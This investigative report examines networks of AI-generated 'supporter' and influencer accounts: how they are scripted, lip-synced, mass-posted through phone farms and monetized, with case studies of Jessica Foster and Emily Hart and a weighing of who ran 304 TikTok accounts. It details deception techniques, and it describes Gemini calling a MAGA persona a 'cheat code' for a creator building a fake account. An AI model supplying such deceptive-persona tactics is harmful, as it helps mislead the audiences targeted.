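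The maker then needs a script for her, and can write it, copy it or get it from a chatbot. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels with signs of AI in their scripts, pictures, narration, thumbnails and descriptions. At least one channel had left some of a chatbot's framing text in its video descriptions. Some captions and bios on the pro-Trump accounts contained errors such as "presidont" and "Republican&Proud". Chatbots rarely make such errors, so a person probably typed that text, even if software wrote the spoken lines.

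Software then turns the script into speech and moves the avatar's lips to match. This takes little footage. In the Canadian network that Steel described, one Instagram account copied the first 21 seconds of an American creator's video about dating and looped them, forwards and backwards, for 200 seconds while an AI voice talked about tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Her hair and eyes closely matched the original, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 is identical. The correlation for her mouth was only 0.61 because software had redrawn it. Someone inventing a supporter can loop and lip-sync an AI-generated clip in the same way, without copying real footage.

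The last two steps are posting the videos and making more of whatever gets views. Once the method works, output can grow quickly. The Canadian network went from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 accounts posting 108 a day in about three months.

Making these accounts doesn't require an actor, a camera or a studio, but a person still has to choose the audience and the message, arrange for the accounts, and usually check the results. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* describes how this works at Doublespeed, a San Francisco company that sells AI influencers to advertisers. AI generates the accounts and posts, and a human does what the company says is the last 5%, as "touch up". Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, citing a New York Magazine profile of the founder, reports that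 the accounts still needed human input in mid-2026.

### Why the same sentences and faces recur

The videos of three women who each offer Trump supporters their friendship follow a template, so the second and third needed no new ideas. The sentence, the caption and the group of companions stay the same, while the woman and the sports venue change. All three captions are missing the same space, so someone probably wrote the caption once and pasted it three times.

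A maker can also reuse the same face with different scripts. In October 2026 an account in the Canadian network posted six videos built on one clip of a real creator, each with a different script. In one he said that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. This kind of reuse would explain why the Times kept finding the same blonde with braids on the same farm.

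Some companies sell ready-made templates. The research group AI Forensics examined tools that offer people who want to go viral a catalogue of topics, situations and formats, with suggested prompts. *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* (Angelo, 2026) describes an update that made it easier to put an invented character into an existing video. One scene with interchangeable women is now an ordinary commercial product, so two customers may post very similar videos without knowing of each other. The update came in October, months after the pro-Trump videos appeared, so it can't show how anyone made them.

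The same template can be used for many products and public figures. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that weeping AI women on TikTok promoted AI companions, "wellness" services and trackers for weight-loss drugs. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found a Facebook network that used one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

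The makers of the "made a friend" videos could have used AI to vary the wording. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. It concludes that AI's main danger was its efficiency more than its realism. One use it describes is "AIPasta", in which AI rewords a single message into many versions that seem to come from different people. The video makers varied the woman, which is harder, but kept the same sentence. They may have been careless or found that the sentence worked.

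### What AI Forensics measured

AI Forensics calls accounts that use generative AI to automate their posts "Agentic AI Accounts". These accounts post in bulk and quickly test which videos TikTok will recommend. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examines what people see when they search TikTok and Instagram. In June 2025, the researchers searched both platforms from Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, and examined the top 30 results for each. Two people judged each post separately, without seeing its labels or hashtags.

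About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, but the researchers found only 13 such posts on Instagram. Agentic AI Accounts posted 121 of the 140 different AI videos on TikTok. Much of the AI material about Trump was satire that few viewers would take for real, such as videos of him as a toddler.

The researchers counted an account as "agentic" if its ten latest posts consisted entirely of AI imagery. This doesn't measure how much of the work is automated, since someone who worked on every AI video by hand would also qualify. The 121 videos therefore show that accounts specialising in AI imagery dominated AI video in these searches, but not that those accounts were automated.

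A larger study followed later that year. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, monitored 354 TikTok accounts from 13 August to 13 September 2025. The accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views in all, though only 9,898 of the posts dated from the month of monitoring. The researchers sorted the accounts into three types:

| Type | What it posts | Accounts |
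|---|---|---|
| Mono-topic | One format, repeated with slight variations | 233 (65.8%) |
| Poly-topic | Many formats, usually following trends | 67 (18.9%) |
| Hybrid | AI-narrated stories over a mix of AI, stock and found footage | 18 (5.1%) |

The other 36 accounts have no type in these figures, probably because 35 accounts had become inaccessible before the researchers could examine them closely.

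An account that posts only friendly Trump supporters would be mono-topic. The accounts that mixed Trump with sport, religion and entertainment look more like the poly-topic type, and the voiceover channels that NewsGuard found in 2024 resemble the hybrids. The Times did not classify its accounts by type, so the share of each type among them could be quite different.

The researchers found the 354 accounts by using a TikTok account in Italy to watch AI videos to the end and skip the rest, then noting what TikTok recommended. This is a good way to find AI accounts that reach people, but it can't show what share of TikTok they make up. It also probably favours successful accounts, so we can't infer much about a typical one from the 4.5 billion views.

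In the study, how much an account posted was only weakly related to how many views it got. Of the 354 accounts, 205 added posts during the month, averaging about 48 each, and the busiest added 374. The correlation between posting and views was 0.20, so differences in output accounted for about 4% of the variation in views. None of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. A few hits often brought in more views than many other posts combined. Most of the videos on the ten most viewed accounts came from the same prompt or a slightly edited version of it.

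Marketing firms apply a similar theory to human creators. According to an August report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some political efforts hire companies that pay little-known creators small sums for large numbers of posts. These companies expect hundreds of nearly identical posts to produce a hit more often than one post by a big influencer for the same money. One woman posted dozens of videos promoting Tom Steyer in California's primary, then appeared weeks later on another account complaining about the cost of living "here in Michigan". AI makes this strategy cheaper because nobody has to be paid for each appearance.

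### What a post costs

Zuhair Lakhani told the Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that each of the pro-Trump posts probably cost about $1 to $3 to generate. Lakhani co-founded Doublespeed, which sells this kind of service, so he should know the costs, but he also benefits if potential clients think such videos are cheap.

The prices Lakhani's company charges are a partial check on his estimate. Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale* reports a basic plan at $1,500 a month and a premium plan at $7,500 for up to 3,000 posts. The premium plan works out to $2.50 a post if a client uses the whole allowance, or $5 if they use half. The lower figure is within Lakhani's range, although it covers a full service and his estimate covers only generation. The prices and the estimate also come from the same company, so they are not independent.

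The one account the Times followed over time posted 37 videos in about ten weeks, roughly a third of the pace of the active accounts in the AI Forensics study. If each of the 304 accounts had posted 37 videos, the total of 11,248 videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000 to generate. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what anyone spent, and the account may not have been typical. The total would be about $3,000 to $9,000 with an average of ten videos per account, and about $30,000 to $91,000 with an average of 100.

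Nothing shows that one operator ran all the accounts, so a single operator may have paid much less than the total. Making 37 videos for each of the 13 accounts with the misspelled bio would have cost between $481 and $1,443, which a hobbyist could afford.

The calculation leaves out the operator's time, the phones or computers, and any money spent to make the accounts look popular. Fake engagement is easy to buy. In tests by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 units of it. Nobody has shown that the operators of the pro-Trump accounts bought fake engagement.

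### Phone farms and the companies behind them

To post from hundreds of accounts, some companies use a *phone farm*, a large set of smartphones that one operator can control together. Older phone farms mostly produced spam texts, fake reviews and fake engagement, according to Futurism's *Spam as Service*. Doublespeed uses one to run AI influencers' accounts.

*Doublespeed*, a company profile on the website of its investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says one person can do what once took "a 30-person creator team and $40,000 at 10% of the cost". Ten per cent would be $4,000, which is between the prices of the two plans. But the profile doesn't give a period or a number of posts, so readers can't work out a price per video or check the claim against a real team. The profile lists only four employees at Doublespeed.

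Better evidence that the phone farm exists came from a hacker who broke into Doublespeed's systems and reported the weakness to the company on 31 October 2025. 404 Media reported that he could control more than 1,000 phones, which the company was using to manage at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. The accounts advertised language apps, dating apps, a Bible app, supplements and a massager, according to a passage of that report quoted in Slashdot's *Doublespeed Hack Reveals What Its AI-Generated Accounts Are Promoting*. Many of the posts did not disclose that they were advertisements. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that another hacker later tried to make the accounts post memes calling the investor the "antichrist".

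The company's success is harder to establish. Lakhani said on a podcast that one client got 4.7 million views in under a month from 15 accounts, an average of over 300,000 per account, but as a founder he had reason to pick his best example. The company also claims to have about 6,000 companies on its waiting list, though Gizmodo judged that attention was the only thing the company had clearly produced so far.

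Lakhani told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached Doublespeed, and that it had declined to work with political campaigns because of "a moral compass thing". The products listed in the 404 Media report are consistent with this, though the list may be incomplete. Lakhani added that "a lot of companies" were taking political contracts, which he described as bigger and very tempting, but the Times does not name any of these companies. The Times report also does not connect Doublespeed to the 304 accounts.

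Reporters have since found companies mass-producing American political videos, but with real people on camera. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, described YouTube personalities such as "William", who sits at a kitchen table and reads scripts about politicians. His videos had more than 14 million views. The Next Web named one supplier, Virelox, which creates such accounts quickly for paying clients. Its co-founder claimed a network of more than 500 "ghost creators" with billions of views a month, but nobody has audited that claim. These businesses make Lakhani's statement plausible, but his word is still the main evidence for political work with fully AI-generated people.

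## How do AI influencers make money?

If a video costs only $1 to $3 to generate, an AI influencer doesn't need to earn much to be worth running. Most of them probably make money in roughly the same way. Their posts reach strangers, some of whom follow the account, and then either a few followers buy something or another business pays to reach them.

### Routes to income

Some of the money can come from the platforms. According to 404 Media's *America's polarization has become the world's side hustle*, every social media platform has a program that shares advertising revenue with creators or pays them directly when their posts go viral. An account in such a program doesn't need to sell a product, so its operator could make a living from friendly Trump supporters alone. Outsiders can't easily tell which accounts are in these programs. Indicator's *How to tell if a social media account is monetized*,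 a guide for investigators, calls it "a bit tricky". Tuquero (2026) writes in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* that Facebook told her the pages she had reported were not monetized, though their owners could still have been earning money elsewhere.

Many AI influencers sell sexual images through subscription sites. Fans pay to subscribe or unlock particular posts, and can also tip the performer. The best-known site, OnlyFans, requires a verified human behind every account, but its smaller competitor Fanvue allows AI-generated performers. The influencer's free Instagram or TikTok account advertises the paid page, which is linked in the bio.

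Others sell merchandise, like the account AFP found that linked to MAGA-themed artwork. Operators can also sell advertising. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* describes 23 Instagram accounts, with more than 2 million followers in total, that showed AI-generated women wearing the logo of the betting site 1win. The accounts did not link to the site, which is restricted in the United States, and it is unclear whether 1win paid for the publicity. Some operators sell their accounts, although Meta's rules forbid it.

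Some accounts probably lead followers to scams. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine", which had 31,000 followers and AI-generated videos of tearful soldiers, linked to a website with job listings for a maritime company. Tuquero found that the phone number used to register the website had been connected to fraud campaigns.

All of these routes need followers, so the accounts ask for them. One of the AI soldiers, soaked and freezing, asks, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?" The Texan in the red MAGA hat offers to follow back anyone who follows him. Following back takes the operator almost no effort, and the viewer only has to tap a button. Accepting also shows the operator that a person likes Trump and responds to friendly strangers. Someone selling MAGA T-shirts would want to know the first, and a romance scammer would want to know both. But people who follow an account only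 to gain a follower may never look at it again, so a large following built this way may be worth little.

Daniel Schiff of GRAIL told Tuquero that once an account has enough followers, it may start posting links to anything from clothing to intimate content. In one video, a crying soldier promoted a "shop link" in the account's bio, but the bio had no link. The owner may have removed the link, not yet added it, or copied the script from an account that had a shop.

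### Jessica Foster

The most successful known example is Jessica Foster, an AI-generated blonde woman presented as a soldier, though the Army has no record of her. In her first Instagram video, she sat under an American flag in a tight shirt, and the caption invited any "straight guy that likes a American army girl" to comment. Her operator posted over 50 more photos and videos in the next four months, according to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

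Foster's posts showed an implausible range of events. In them, she met Trump at least six times in early 2026, by The Daily Beast's count, and he gave her roses in the Oval Office on Valentine's Day. She also took selfies with Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky, held the captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, had pillow fights with other female soldiers, and gave a speech at the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled reference to Trump's Board of Peace. Her uniform had conflicting insignia that identified her as a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger school and a one-star general.

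Her posts received more than 100,000 comments, or about 2,000 each. Some commenters pointed out that she was AI-generated, but many sent heart-eyed emojis or praised her looks.

Sources disagree about when she first appeared. The Post dates her first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, and The Daily Beast also reports that she was posting in November. Diaz (2026), in *Post-truth and beyond*, originally a Fast Company article, wrote that the profile went live on 14 December. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) notes both dates and uses the earlier one. November is the better-supported date because the Post describes the Thanksgiving video itself. Diaz doesn't explain the later date, which could be a mistake or refer to a change to the profile.

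The reports also differ slightly on her follower count. Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* put it just under a million, while Diaz and the Post put it above. The difference is probably due to rounding rather than growth, since the article with the lower figure cites Diaz's and so must have come out later. She had about a million followers by mid-March, but nobody has established how many of them were real people.

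Her Instagram bio read "america first", followed by "yes i have one" and a finger pointing to an OnlyFans link. Subscribing was free, and the money came from selling fetish content, mainly photos of feet, and from tips, which Diaz reported could exceed $100 on a single post. The Daily Beast, citing Diaz's article, overstated this as "hundreds of dollars per post". Her total income is unknown.

The men who tipped Jessica Foster on OnlyFans may also have been paying for pictures of someone else. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that, according to OnlyFans, the page belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified. The photos there seemed to show a real woman who kept her face out of the picture.

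About a week later, the Post reported that OnlyFans had removed the page for breaking its rules, which require creators to be verified adults. NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* took this to mean that the creator had not been verified, which contradicts the earlier statement. But a verified creator can break other rules. According to Diaz, OnlyFans also requires AI-generated images to look like the verified person and carry an AI tag. Or OnlyFans may have given one of the reporters wrong information.

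Foster moved to Fanvue, where her new page gained more than 10,000 likes within days. After the Post asked her operator for comment, the only reply from the Instagram account was a new photo of Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Meta later removed the account. NDTV reported that other accounts with the same images then appeared. Anyone can save the pictures and start a new account, so the people behind the copies may have had nothing to do with the original.

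Foster's account was one of ten that Silverman and Mantzarlis found using fake celebrity photos to attract men to paid pages. The accounts had nearly 3 million followers between them. Foster's photos showed her with Trump and the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. Diaz first came across her in Spanish sports coverage of a fake picture of her with Messi at the White House. Two of the other accounts featured AI-generated policewomen who appeared with Trump, Leonardo DiCaprio and Will Ferrell.

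The method also works without politics. Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* describes an AI-generated woman whose pictures with the wrestler John Cena received more than 3.2 million likes. Similar accounts may use pictures with the president in the same way, to attract customers.

### Emily Hart

The person behind Foster remains anonymous, but the creator of Emily Hart has given interviews. He is a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who uses the pseudonym Sam. EJ Dickson told his story in WIRED in April 2026, and Sam later spoke to the podcast Close All Tabs for KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*.

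Sam was short of money, had licensing exams to pay for and hoped to move to the United States, according to Ars Technica's *Indian med student rakes in thousands with AI-generated MAGA hottie* (2026). He told KQED that part-time student jobs in India paid about a dollar an hour. He had already tried selling study notes and making AI videos for YouTube when he saw an Instagram account featuring "a blonde military girl that uploads pictures with Donald Trump". He didn't name the account, but it sounds like Foster's, which had been online for over a month when he started Emily Hart in January.

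He first tried to create an Indian woman, but the images looked fake to him and he concluded that Indian men were less willing to pay. Generic pictures of attractive women also drew little interest. He asked Google's chatbot Gemini for advice and later gave WIRED a transcript. Gemini told him that a generic "hot girl" would have a million competitors, Moneywise reports. It suggested several ways to stand out and called the "MAGA/conservative niche" a "cheat code", saying that older conservative men in the US often had more money to spend and were more loyal. A Gemini spokesperson told WIRED that the chatbot is designed to give politically neutral answers.

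The result was a nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City, drank beer and went ice fishing in a bikini. Gemini also suggested her name. Sam put her in a MAGA cap because it appealed to the audience and covered her hair, which the image generator often got wrong. It also made mistakes with her eyes, so she wore sunglasses, even indoors and at night.

Sam's captions opposed abortion and immigration, though he told KQED that he believed none of them. The more divisive they were, the more people responded. Comments from angry liberals also made the posts more visible. He also made short videos that showed a picture of Emily in a swimsuit for a fraction of a second. Viewers replayed the videos to see the picture, and he believed that Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality.

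Fans could then subscribe to her Fanvue page, where he sold explicit images he had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They could also buy T-shirts, including one that read "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats." He was most surprised that some subscribers tipped $10 or $20 just to get a reply, which Fanvue's software could write for him.

His figures vary between the two accounts:

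| | WIRED | KQED |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | More than 10,000 within a month | 1,000 after three weeks, then 14,000 to 15,000 a week later |
| Views | 3, 5 or 10 million for "every reel" | 20 million in about a week |
| Work per day | 30 to 50 minutes | 30 minutes to an hour |
| Income | A few thousand dollars a month | A few thousand dollars within days |

The follower figures are reasonably consistent, but Sam gave conflicting view counts. He told WIRED, in a remark that NDTV quoted, that every reel got millions of views. He told KQED that his reels normally got 200 or 300 views, and that the ones with the hidden swimsuit picture got 10,000 to 50,000. He may have been describing an early period to KQED, but even then, not every reel got millions of views.

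His income is the hardest figure to check, because neither KQED nor ThePrint's account of the WIRED article mentions payment records. Thirty to 50 minutes a day is 15 to 25 hours a month, so if "a few thousand dollars" a month means $3,000, he was earning $120 to $200 an hour. That would explain why he called it easy money. Instagram removed the account for "fraudulent" activity in February, a month or two after it began, so the monthly figure can't reflect a long period of success on Instagram.

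After WIRED's article, an X user quoted by ThePrint objected that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. The Instagram account had been gone for about two months by then, so the user was probably looking at Emily's Facebook account, which was still active, or at a copy. Those figures are therefore little evidence of how popular the Instagram account was. Gadget Review's *MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Exposed as Indian Man* reports that Facebook then removed its account too.

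Sam didn't label Emily as AI-generated on Instagram, but he says he told people who paid on Fanvue. Two or three wrote back that they had already guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump. Other subscribers asked whether she was real, then told her about their marriages and the deaths of their parents. If Sam's account is right, the deception mattered more for attracting an audience than for keeping customers. But this group is small and self-selected, since people who felt cheated may have left without writing to him.

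### What the two cases say about motive

Emily Hart's posts were pro-Trump, anti-immigrant and divisive, but the man who wrote them disliked Trump. He also tried a liberal version, which failed. His case shows that an operator can produce convincing partisan material purely for money, so an account's message is poor evidence of its owner's politics.

The motive behind Foster's account is less clear, because her operator has never explained it. Profit is the obvious motive, since her paid page sells foot pictures, but the operator could also want influence. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the Post that operators could turn such accounts to spreading propaganda, and that no one yet knows whether Foster's will keep to selling pictures.

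The hundreds of other accounts may not have worked the same way. Foster attracted reporters because she was enormously popular, and both she and Hart had paid pages that reporters could find by following a link. An account that sells nothing has no such page to find, so exposed cases will tend to be commercial even if many of the unexposed ones are not. Foster and Hart were also Instagram characters who appeared mainly in still images, whereas the Times's 304 accounts posted videos on TikTok.

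Many accounts had no visible product, and Tuquero wrote that many of the fake military accounts did not appear to seek money. An account with an empty bio may add links later, as Schiff noted. Its owner could also be earning payments from a platform, planning to sell the account, or have given up before earning anything. But a political operator's account would look the same, since a person paid to spread a message has no reason to sell merchandise.

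In August 2026, Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Some of the accounts posed as everyday Americans, and the operators used AI to make some of the posts, including memes. The accounts posted anti-Republican material, so they aren't evidence about who ran the pro-Trump accounts, but they show that an influence operation can use AI-assisted accounts that pose as Americans.

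Watching the accounts for longer would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because an owner building an audience to sell to should eventually have added a link, changed the subject or handed the account to someone else. Payment records would help more, since they show which accounts a platform paid and where it sent the money.

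## Who ran the 304 accounts?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly identified the operator of any of the 304 TikTok accounts. TikTok blamed spammers but named none. In the Times article that The Star reprinted, experts said it was difficult to tell whether the accounts came from a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else. They could also have come from an American political group, or from several unrelated people who copied the same template. We would expect to find different evidence under each of these six explanations.

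| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What reporters saw |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers seeking engagement | Mixed topics, appeals for followers, products or scams | All of these on some accounts, but no visible product on many others |
| Content farm working for a client | A steady message, and start and stop dates that fit a contract | Shared scripts and avatars, but no client or contract |
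| Foreign influence operation | Themes that suit a government, and links to its known networks | Stilted English and a foreign accent, but no link to a government |
| Domestic political effort | Posts about particular candidates or races, and payments in campaign filings | Praise for Trump, who was not on the ballot, and no payments |
| Experiment | Systematic variation, a limited run and published results | One avatar that changed six times, but no results |
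| Unrelated operators copying a template | Similar scripts, but different products and habits | Linked clusters, and accounts selling very different things |

These explanations overlap. A content farm in Vietnam could work for an American client, and a spammer could copy a script that a campaign had written. Different accounts may also have had different kinds of owners. A single political client would be unlikely to want hair removal creams, tours to China and romance scams, so at least some of the accounts were probably commercial.

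An academic experiment looks unlikely, because researchers would normally publish their results and nobody has. A company testing its video software would have no reason to publish, so a private test is still possible, though it would explain a few accounts more easily than 304.

### TikTok's verdict

TikTok told the Times that it had carefully reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations." It concluded that spammers were using them to mine engagement, which it called "an unfortunate regular occurrence across phones and social media."

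TikTok's opinion carries weight because the company has evidence that outsiders lack. It can check which devices and locations people logged in from, and whether it paid them. The login records could show, for example, whether a supposed Texan and a supposed Floridian were posting from the same phone in another country. The Times had to infer links between accounts from details such as a misspelled bio.

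But TikTok published none of this evidence. It did not say how many operators it found, which countries they were in, how many of the accounts shared devices, or whether any of them had earned money on the platform. TikTok was in the best position to investigate, but without this evidence readers cannot check its conclusion.

TikTok's records are also limited because operators can disguise their location and a phone farm can give every account its own device. More importantly, TikTok wouldn't see a client paying a content farm by bank transfer. Its records would show a business posting repetitive videos from many phones, just as they would for ordinary spam. TikTok's review is therefore good evidence that no government network with devices already known to TikTok ran the accounts, but much weaker evidence that no political client hired a content farm to run them.

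A platform can act without identifying the client. In September, YouTube terminated 20 channels that used paid actors to read political scripts, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). It acted under its spam policies, which apply whether or not someone paid for the message.

TikTok also had a reason to prefer spam as the explanation, since it was less embarrassing. If TikTok had found a covert influence operation, it would have had to admit that hundreds of fake supporters had misled Americans on its platform in an election year, and that a newspaper had noticed first. But a false denial would have been risky, because a government or a rival researcher might later have disproved it. Nobody has published evidence that contradicts TikTok's verdict.

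### What shared scripts and poor English can show

Accounts with the same captions and bios may still have different operators. Those operators could have bought or copied the material, or taken the same course on how to make such posts.

ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes one such course. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, worked with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism to trace a network of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups to a man in Sri Lanka who ran an "online academy" on making money from Facebook. The network mostly posted anti-migrant material for British audiences. His videos taught students to choose a target audience, find trending news with ChatGPT and turn it into AI-generated posts. He recommended political topics because they went viral quickly.

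The pages repeated the same mistakes, including "fallow" for "follow", but these only helped show that the pages belonged together. The man's own training videos linked him to the network by featuring some of the pages. He also asked collaborators who managed the "UK pages" to report how many people they were reaching, so he organised the network but apparently didn't run every page himself. If the pro-Trump accounts worked in a similar way, 13 accounts could share a misspelled bio because 13 different people learned from the same teacher.

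ISD's investigation also complicates the evidence from accounts that post on mixed topics. Some of the network's pages had abruptly changed subject. One page for a Mexican church, for example, started posting AI-generated anti-migrant material. An account that has posted about both Trump and tours to China may likewise have changed hands, and if so, the tour posts are not evidence of who posted the Trump videos.

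Mistakes in running accounts can be better evidence of common control than shared scripts are. Tani describes a YouTube channel that posted, without explanation, a video of a supposedly unconnected commentator. Someone with access to both channels could easily make that mistake, but someone copying a rival's script could not. The Times reported no similar mistake among the 304 accounts.

The English on the accounts suggests that some of the operators lived abroad. Phrases such as "follow me first if like my live" don't read like fluent English, and the avatar that Trump reposted began with a heavy foreign accent. However, many people in the United States also speak English as a second language, and users can give an AI voice any accent.

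Even if the operators were abroad, they may not have worked for a government. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers. His accounts called for the deportation of all Muslims from the UK. One AI-generated video showed Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in Islamic dress, calling Britain "a proud Muslim country". The man also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran.

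He said he earned about $1,500 a month from the page through Meta's payments to creators. He told the reporters, in Urdu, that his English was poor and that he had not looked at the videos' content. The reporters doubted he could have missed all the visual clues, and he had an obvious reason to claim ignorance. But his account of how he worked is plausible, since he used AI for nearly everything, including the page's name. He had learned the business from other creators and YouTube tutorials, and was teaching it to his own students.

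The misspelled pro-Trump accounts fit someone like him at least as well as they fit an intelligence service. But poor English doesn't rule out a government, which can hire contractors who write badly.

### Was a government or a campaign involved?

Russia did use AI-generated videos to influence the midterms, according to American intelligence agencies. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, described a classified report on the campaign, according to which Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and in the elections.

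Researchers linked particular videos to known Russian networks. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher to a network called Matryoshka. In the videos, which carried the logos of real news outlets, the celebrities appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Researchers from Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University attributed other videos to a different operation, Storm-1516. Those videos baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault.

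The pro-Trump avatars were invented people on TikTok, while both sets of Russian videos appeared on X and targeted or impersonated famous people. Posts from Russian bots could gain as many as 200,000 views in an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Comments on the pro-Trump avatars' posts suggested to researchers that many users thought they were real people, although bots may have inflated the avatars' engagement too.

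These differences make a link to Matryoshka or Storm-1516 less likely. Alethea's researchers helped identify the Talarico videos as Russian, and its analyst Eric Nelson found the nine pro-Trump accounts on YouTube, but the Times did not report that he attributed those accounts to Russia. None of this rules out a government using a new network or a different method.

Zach Parkinson, communications director of the Republican National Committee (RNC), told the Times that the committee had nothing to do with the accounts. He said Republican campaigns should use every tool available, including AI, but that AI was "not a silver bullet" and that "Authenticity is still king."

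Nothing contradicts Parkinson's denial, but it covers only the RNC. Individual campaigns, outside groups, consultants and volunteers could all have made pro-Trump videos without the committee's knowledge. The Times article includes no denials from any of them.

If the 304 accounts had a political client, it would be hard to identify, judging by how campaigns pay real influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) reports that campaigns often pay through several layers of contractors. Candidates for federal office don't have to report what a contractor pays its subcontractors. TikTok forbids paid political posts, which gives everyone involved another reason not to disclose the payments.

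A marketing agency offered a Michigan woman money to make videos about rising costs. When she asked who was paying, the agency named Majority Forward, a group linked to Democrats, and said her posts would not mention it. She was uneasy and showed the emails to the Times. A client who used AI-generated avatars instead would have fewer people who could reveal the arrangement.

So the lack of any known payment for the 304 accounts in campaign filings is weak evidence against a domestic client. The videos are somewhat better evidence. The paid influencers promoted specific candidates, whereas the avatars mainly praised Trump, who wasn't running. A campaign trying to win a House seat would presumably want its candidate's name in the script. But a national group might be happy with general goodwill towards Trump, so the videos are stronger evidence against a local campaign than against a national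 group.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026) reports that the British party Advance UK paid a secretive group to make AI campaign material. The group had created Danny Bones, a fictional white-nationalist rapper whose videos had millions of views. A similar arrangement is possible in the United States, but nobody has found one behind the 304 accounts.

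### How far other investigators got

Investigators of similar networks in 2026 had mixed success identifying who ran them, depending mostly on what kind of evidence the operators had left behind.

In their investigation for Graphika, Sadek and Turner faced much the same problem as the Times. Of the more than 300 assets they found, over 150 used a recurring set of invented personas to comment on world affairs. More than 140 others were YouTube channels with deepfakes of real people, including the television host Rachel Maddow. One persona appeared on 154 channels.

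The same faces, video templates and promoted videos kept recurring, so Sadek and Turner thought the accounts probably shared tools and a strategy for getting views. They could not confirm that the accounts formed one network, identify any operators, or find out where the invented faces came from. Investigators can sometimes match a deepfake to its original footage, but there may be no such footage for a wholly invented face.

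Sadek and Turner thought money might be a motive behind some of the assets. The most common persona appeared in cheaply made videos about gold, silver and investment that seemed designed to maximize views. But criticism of the West and praise for China also recurred, even though much of the commentary was factual and unbiased. A viewer might have suspected a Chinese influence operation from the political videos alone, or spam from the gold videos alone, but Graphika did not claim to have established either.

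Steel and colleagues got further in an investigation published in November, because they could estimate where the Canadian network's operators were. They had timestamps from 3,201 videos, and neither the posting times nor the account registration times fitted North American time zones. Activity fell during the night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts also had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

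From this they concluded that the network was "almost certainly run from outside North America". They were more cautious about the country, because their only evidence for it was the language settings and registrations. An operator can schedule posts for any hour, but faking the posting times, registrations and language settings together would take more effort. None of this evidence identifies a person or an employer.

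The researchers could not establish a motive either. The accounts had no visible way to make money, unlike a network of 340 Facebook pages that the same research centre had described in June, which might suggest political backing. However, the network of 304 accounts was only three months old, so its owners could still have been building an audience to sell to later. The videos also contradicted one another about whether Canada was collapsing or thriving. That could have been a deliberate attempt to sow division, or the owners may have only wanted views and not cared about consistency.

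A researcher could apply the same method to the pro-Trump accounts. An account that claimed to be in Ohio but never posted when it was night in Asia would be suspicious, and a group of accounts with the same unusual hours would be even more suspicious. This would require a list of the accounts and the exact time of each post, and the Times published neither.

The BBC found people behind AI-generated anti-immigration videos aimed at British viewers. Some of the videos were on a Facebook page called Great British People, which claimed to be based in South Yorkshire. The page's creator was in Sri Lanka, according to First News' *Do you think you spot AI content easier than your parents do?* (2026), a children's newspaper's summary of the findings. The BBC traced similar accounts to the United States, Vietnam and the Maldives.

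The Times used Facebook tools, spelling checks and interviews. One of those tools may have been Facebook's list of the countries from which people manage some pages. The Times reported no comparable location data for the TikTok accounts. The interviews probably established the motive, because someone who makes the videos can explain why.

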